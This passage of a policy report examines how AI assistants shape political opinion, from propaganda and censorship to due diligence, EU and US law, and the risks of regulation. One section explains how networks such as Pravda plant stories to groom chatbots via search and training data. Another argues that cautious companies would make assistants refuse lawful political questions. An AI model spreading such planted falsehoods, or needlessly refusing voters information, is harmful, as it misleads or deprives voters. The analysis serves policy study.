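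OpenAI established these facts from accounts on its own service. It could not see operators who used another company's model or ran an open model on their own computers, and it could count only those it caught. The two cases show what such operations look like, but they are not evidence of how common the operations are.

### Planting propaganda for AI to repeat

A campaign that struggles to reach people directly could target the AI assistants they use instead. If enough websites repeat a false story, an assistant may find it in a search, or a future model may learn it in training.

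The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for help spreading it. *LLM grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates. In its test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites linked to the Kremlin, mostly on subjects that more reliable sources had barely covered.

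The second study suggests that planted stories work mainly by filling gaps in news coverage. That fits the test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which assistants debunked most foreign falsehoods, and Wack's finding about stories that fact-checkers had not addressed. A race for the House of Representatives leaves much more room for planted stories than a well-reported event does, as ChatGPT's links to the Kalamazoo Beacon suggest. Propagandists might therefore do better with obscure candidates than with the war in Ukraine.

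Influencing the training text takes far more material. The passages that Waight and colleagues traced to Chinese state media came from hundreds of thousands of articles that the government had spread through its own press. Seven invented journalists could not match that in English, but they might come closer in a language with little text online, especially one spoken mainly in one country. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in such languages.

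### Secrecy, power and the claim of interference

Shaheed's factors for manipulation include concealment and unequal power, and the cases combine them in very different ways:

| Case | What the reader can see | Power over the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules for chatbots | a public law, but often not what an answer omits | very high, since rival services follow the same rules |
| State media in training text | nothing | unclear, and no one directs it |
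| American purchasing rules | public contract terms | indirect, through companies that want the contracts |
| Changes to Grok | published prompts, which few users read | considerable, but users can switch assistants |
| AI-made campaign ads | an obvious advertisement, often without an AI label | low, because rivals can answer |
| Russian and Iranian operations | a false author | usually low |

The most secret attempts to steer what AI says are mostly the weakest. A fake Iranian journalist conceals everything but competes with every other writer, whereas China's censorship rules are public and much more powerful. If, as Alegre and Shull hold, an attempt can interfere with freedom of thought even when it fails, the fake journalist might still count as interference. But a reader in Peru would have trouble bringing a claim against Iran, even if she could prove that it ran the operation, because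 she is outside its jurisdiction.

Campaign ads are the weakest example of interference with opinion, because viewers know the ads are trying to persuade them. A deepfake of an opponent is different because it gives viewers false evidence to reason from. But the opponent can deny it, and ordinary defamation or election fraud laws may deal with it without the need for an absolute right.

The claim is stronger against an owner who secretly changes a political assistant to suit his own views. The July 2025 changes to Grok come close to this, but xAI published the prompts, which weakens the argument about concealment, and users who dislike the result can switch to Claude or Gemini. If xAI had hidden the same instructions, its users would have had much the same complaint as the businessman.

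Chinese censorship gives the strongest rights claim, and its false answers matter more than its refusals because a refusal at least alerts the reader. A student who learns from a chatbot that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist has no reason to look further, and if she did, the government would control most of what she found. A judge would still need evidence that censorship, rather than an ordinary error, produced the answer. She also has no court where she can invoke the Covenant against China, because China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

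## What states and companies are asked to do

A voter whom ChatGPT has misinformed has no claim against OpenAI under the Covenant, so she depends on other standards. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles endorsed by the Human Rights Council in 2011, are the most widely accepted standard for companies. Under the Principles, states must protect people against abuses by companies, as treaties such as the Covenant already require. Companies should respect human rights everywhere they operate, even where local law asks less of them. States and companies should both offer a remedy to people whose rights a company has harmed.

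Only the states' duty is legally binding. No court enforces the Principles themselves against a company, although customers, investors and governments can make following them a condition of doing business.

### Due diligence for an election summary

Under the Principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of assessing harm, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting them. This would apply, for example, to a search company that plans to show AI summaries for election searches in a country with two official languages, six months before a vote.

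A company would start by assessing who could be harmed. Its staff might put 500 real voter questions to the system in both languages and check the answers against official records. They should also talk to small parties, speakers of the less common language and editors of local papers, who may know of problems the engineers haven't thought of.

The company would then rank the problems by severity. Suppose two million people ask for the registration deadline and 1%, or 20,000, get the wrong date. If one in ten of them relies on it, 2,000 people lose their vote, and this can't be reversed after election day. A summary that puts the government's case first may reach more people but probably does each of them less harm. The company should correct the deadline errors first, because the Principles give priority to the most severe harms and to those that delay would make irreversible.

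To act on the findings, a company has to change the product, under a manager with the authority and budget to do it. The company could replace the summary with a link to the election office whenever someone asks about deadlines, and show a list of candidates only if it is complete. Google took a step of this kind, whatever its reasons, when it switched from summaries to links for many election questions in February 2026.

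The company's responsibility also depends on its part in the harm. If its model invents a deadline, the company has caused the harm and should stop it. If the summary repeats a false claim from a partisan website, the company has contributed to harm that someone else began. It should stop contributing and use whatever influence it has over the site, for example by leaving the site out of summaries until the site corrects the claim.

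The staff would repeat the test every week until the vote, adding new questions each time to find and fix errors they don't already know about. The company would then report error rates for each language, even where they are high.

Providing a remedy for errors would be the biggest change from current practice. The company could record which searches returned the wrong date and show those users a correction. A candidate missing from a list would need a way to complain and, in the last week of a campaign, get an answer within a day.

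A weakness of due diligence is that the company runs the whole process and chooses what to publish. An EU directive would make due diligence compulsory for very large companies, but the EU has narrowed the directive and postponed its application.

### Recommendations from experts

In their Joint Declaration of October 2025, the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR experts ask states to make due diligence a legal duty at every stage of an AI system's life, with independent external scrutiny. They also ask governments to require due diligence from any company that sells them AI. The experts want states to counter the concentration of market power, fund models that serve minority languages, and set up bodies that test the effects of generative AI on free expression and publish detailed findings.

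The experts also ask newsrooms to name a person accountable for their use of AI. They ask technology companies not to use journalists' work, for instance in AI summaries, "without consent, attribution or compensation". The wording leaves it unclear whether a publisher should get all three, but following this request would change AI search more than following any other in the declaration. Four experts wrote the declaration and no government negotiated it. It is not binding, so its influence depends on whether courts, lawmakers and companies choose to follow it.

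Irene Khan, then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, presented her final report to the Human Rights Council in June 2026. She argues that international law has no gaps here and that states lack the will to apply it, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*. Khan says AI search summaries are one cause of publishers' falling audiences and advertising income, and notes that media organisations are struggling financially in more than 160 countries. She recommends independent regulation of platforms, compulsory due diligence, and rules that let people take their data to a competing service.

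At a press conference published by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, Khan blamed governments as well as companies. She said states often regulate in order to censor, and asked for "smart regulation" by bodies free from political influence. She also called for breaking the monopoly of the largest companies.

Her report is not binding either. In the debate that followed, the EU pointed to its own digital laws, India complained of bias and China rejected several findings, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice. Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* reports that on 6 July the Council unanimously adopted a resolution asking governments to keep restrictions on expression lawful, necessary and proportionate. As a political commitment by governments, the resolution carries more weight than an expert's advice but creates no new legal duty.

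The Council of Europe's media committee adopted the guidance note on generative AI in December 2025, according to IRIS's *CDMSI adopts Guidance Note on generative AI implications for freedom of expression* (2026). On 8 April 2026 the ministers' deputies, who represent the member governments, only "took note" of it, as the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026) records. This means they acknowledged the note without adopting it. The same day they adopted a recommendation on online safety, but it concerns platforms that host users' posts and is not binding.

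The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) asks states to set up independent observatories with permanent testing environments, carry out special assessments during election periods, and consider public alternatives to commercial AI services. It also recommends giving explanations to people harmed by AI, allowing collective claims for harm to society, and letting regulators suspend a product until its maker corrects it.

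The Council's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, so it can create binding duties, but it leaves each party some choice in how to deal with private companies. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Binding rules in Europe

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful AI manipulation has applied since February 2025, and formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act Next Level Applies as of 2 August 2026*. The businessman who secretly tells his AI assistant to favour a candidate might break the ban. A regulator would have to establish that a distorted vote counts as "significant harm", but the European Commission's guidance on the ban focuses on physical, psychological and financial harm.

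The Act also classifies AI intended to influence voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But the EU has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

Since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, must disclose that AI produced it. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says that a cursory check is not enough, and that the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after the editor signs off.

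An editor who checks an AI-drafted headline about pensions against the story does not have to label it, but a newspaper that lets AI add bullet points automatically must label them. An AI-written voter guide like the Ballot Brief would probably need a label if it published unreviewed profiles of European candidates.

The rule leaves out much of the AI text that people read about politics. The Commission's guidelines exclude chatbot replies that only the person who asked can see, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out. ChatGPT must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but most users already know that. AI Overviews are harder to classify because Google generates them for one searcher at a time, like chatbot replies, but shows them on an ordinary search page.

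Providers must also mark AI output so that other software can detect it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, exempts texts under roughly 150 words, including many summaries, from invisible watermarks. National authorities enforce most of these rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

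The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services endanger civic discourse or elections, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Google Search has had these duties since 2023, and in March 2024 the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were handling the electoral risks of generative AI in search. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, but the duties begin only when the Commission designates a service.

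The European Media Freedom Act fits AI-generated news less well. It recognises people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media, which is close to the pluralism that human rights law expects states to guarantee. It also requires very large platforms to warn news organisations before removing or restricting their content, and the Commission published guidelines on this in February 2026 (Bellissens (2026), in *Publication of guidelines relating to Article 18 of EMFA*). This protects a newspaper whose post Facebook wants to delete, but a newspaper that an AI summary ignores gets no warning because nothing has been deleted.

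Competition authorities have intervened more directly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI training, according to ICLE, an American think tank. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI answers. Germany's media authorities have concluded that AI search summaries and chatbot answers are media content subject to national regulation (PYMNTS, *German Media Regulator Brings Google AI Overviews Under National Media Law*, 2026).

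### Limits on American law

American courts would probably strike down some of these measures. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority applied similar reasoning to social media feeds and said a state may not alter a platform's mix of posts to make it more balanced. A law requiring ChatGPT to list every candidate could fail for the same reason if courts regard its answers as OpenAI's speech.

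US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they were. The same year, another federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. A rule that makes companies disclose plain facts, such as that an answer comes from AI, has a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

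The Covenant does little to change this, because the United States declared when it ratified the treaty that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. The government has more freedom when it buys AI than when it regulates it, and the order on "woke AI" uses that freedom. Khan criticised Washington's efforts to influence how other countries regulate AI and technology companies (Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’*).

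### Do the measures work?

Labels are meant to stop people from mistaking AI text for a person's work, and they do if readers notice them. But in the experiment on labelled messages, people believed the label and still changed their views about as much as they did without it. Orchinik and Rand's warning that AI can be told to argue for one side reduced persuasion. A label that reads only "AI-generated" gives readers no such reason for caution. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the new rules to improve transparency and accountability but not to solve wider problems such as foreign interference.

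Pew found that people hardly ever click links to sources, which limits how much the links can help readers catch errors or send visitors back to publishers. They still help the few people who check, including journalists and researchers. A link to the official election office may do more good, because a voter looking for her polling place has a reason to click it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such links lead fewer people to miss a deadline.

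Letting publishers keep their reporting out of AI Overviews is meant to address their loss of income. In the best experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that hiding the whole Overview brought back many clicks, but they did not test what happens when a single newspaper opts out. That removes only the newspaper's own reporting. The Overview stays at the top of the page and draws on competitors, so the newspaper could lose its place in the answer without regaining its visitors.

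Readers might also be worse off if the models fall back on party material, as they did in Japan. Paying news outlets could keep journalism in the answers, although deals with a few large outlets might skew the sources towards them.

Outside audits reveal errors and omissions that an individual reader can't see. Companies sometimes respond to these audits, as Google did after NPR's test of foreign propaganda, but they can fix the answers to the published questions without fixing the answers to similar ones. Auditors should therefore keep some questions secret, and a company that pays its own auditor, as the Digital Services Act requires, should not choose the questions.

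Researcher access matters most for freedom of thought, because outsiders can't otherwise observe how months of conversation with a chatbot affect someone's opinions. Researchers currently make do with browser extensions or developer interfaces that may not behave like the public apps. Access doesn't directly protect anyone, so its value depends on what regulators and companies do with the findings.

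Logs of political conversations could expose thoughts that, on Shaheed's reading, people are free not to reveal. Researchers should therefore work with conversations that users have agreed to share, or with totals that identify nobody.

### Who decides what is accurate?

The main objection to many of these rules is that they give governments power over political speech. A regulator who can punish inaccurate answers has to decide what is accurate. Even the answer to an empirical question, such as how much a pension reform would save, often depends on figures from the ministry that wants the reform. A regulator who treated official figures as the standard could punish an AI assistant for giving the unions' estimate. A neutrality rule would be worse, because people disagree about what is neutral.

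Cautious companies would add to the problem. If a company can be fined for a bad answer but not for a refusal, it will refuse. The voter then loses the information and cannot challenge the decision in court, because no official has banned anything. The Digital Services Act is open to this criticism because it does not define "civic discourse", and a company could reduce its risks by quietly suppressing lawful material.

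Laws also outlast the governments that pass them. China's rules for generative AI list improving the accuracy and reliability of output among providers' duties, alongside upholding core socialist values. Governments that weaken the rule of law almost always begin by trying to control the media, according to Liberties' *Media Freedom Report 2026*. Khan's 2025 report on elections found that some states had attacked independent media and criminalised political expression in the name of fighting disinformation (ReliefWeb).

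ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, argues that policy addresses the risks that expression creates but neglects the threats to expression. An assessment with this gap would count every false answer as a harm but leave out true answers that a filter had blocked. It would have missed the assistant's refusal to discuss Norway's Frosta case.

Supporters of regulation can reply that most of the measures, such as making companies publish their error rates, open their systems to researchers or let newspapers opt out, do not require officials to judge political content. Rules about content can be limited to facts the law already fixes, such as the election date and the official list of candidates. Companies can check these facts, and courts can decide whether the regulator got them wrong.

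They can also reply that companies can still control political speech when governments stay out. Elon Musk's company changed Grok's political answers within days, and people who disliked the new answers could not appeal. Competition rules limit that power without giving it to a minister, because people can leave an assistant more easily when there are good alternatives.

The Council of Europe's note partly addresses ARTICLE 19's concern. It asks governments to assess a proposed safeguard before introducing it, so that the safeguard does not itself restrict expression. Such provisions are hard to enforce, but this one does recognize blocked answers as a harm.

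A government can also abuse rules that never mention content, for example by demanding documents and tests only from companies it dislikes. This is harder to do unnoticed when the duties apply to every large provider and anyone can read the results.

The objection is strongest against rules that judge the answers themselves, and Germany may be heading towards such rules. Its media treaty already requires journalistic websites to check the truth of news with appropriate care. If the media authorities applied that duty to AI Overviews, they would decide whether a political answer was careful enough. German law keeps these authorities independent of the government, and they have supervised private broadcasters for decades. But in a country where the ruling party appoints the regulator, the regulator could use the same power to decide what an assistant says about the opposition.
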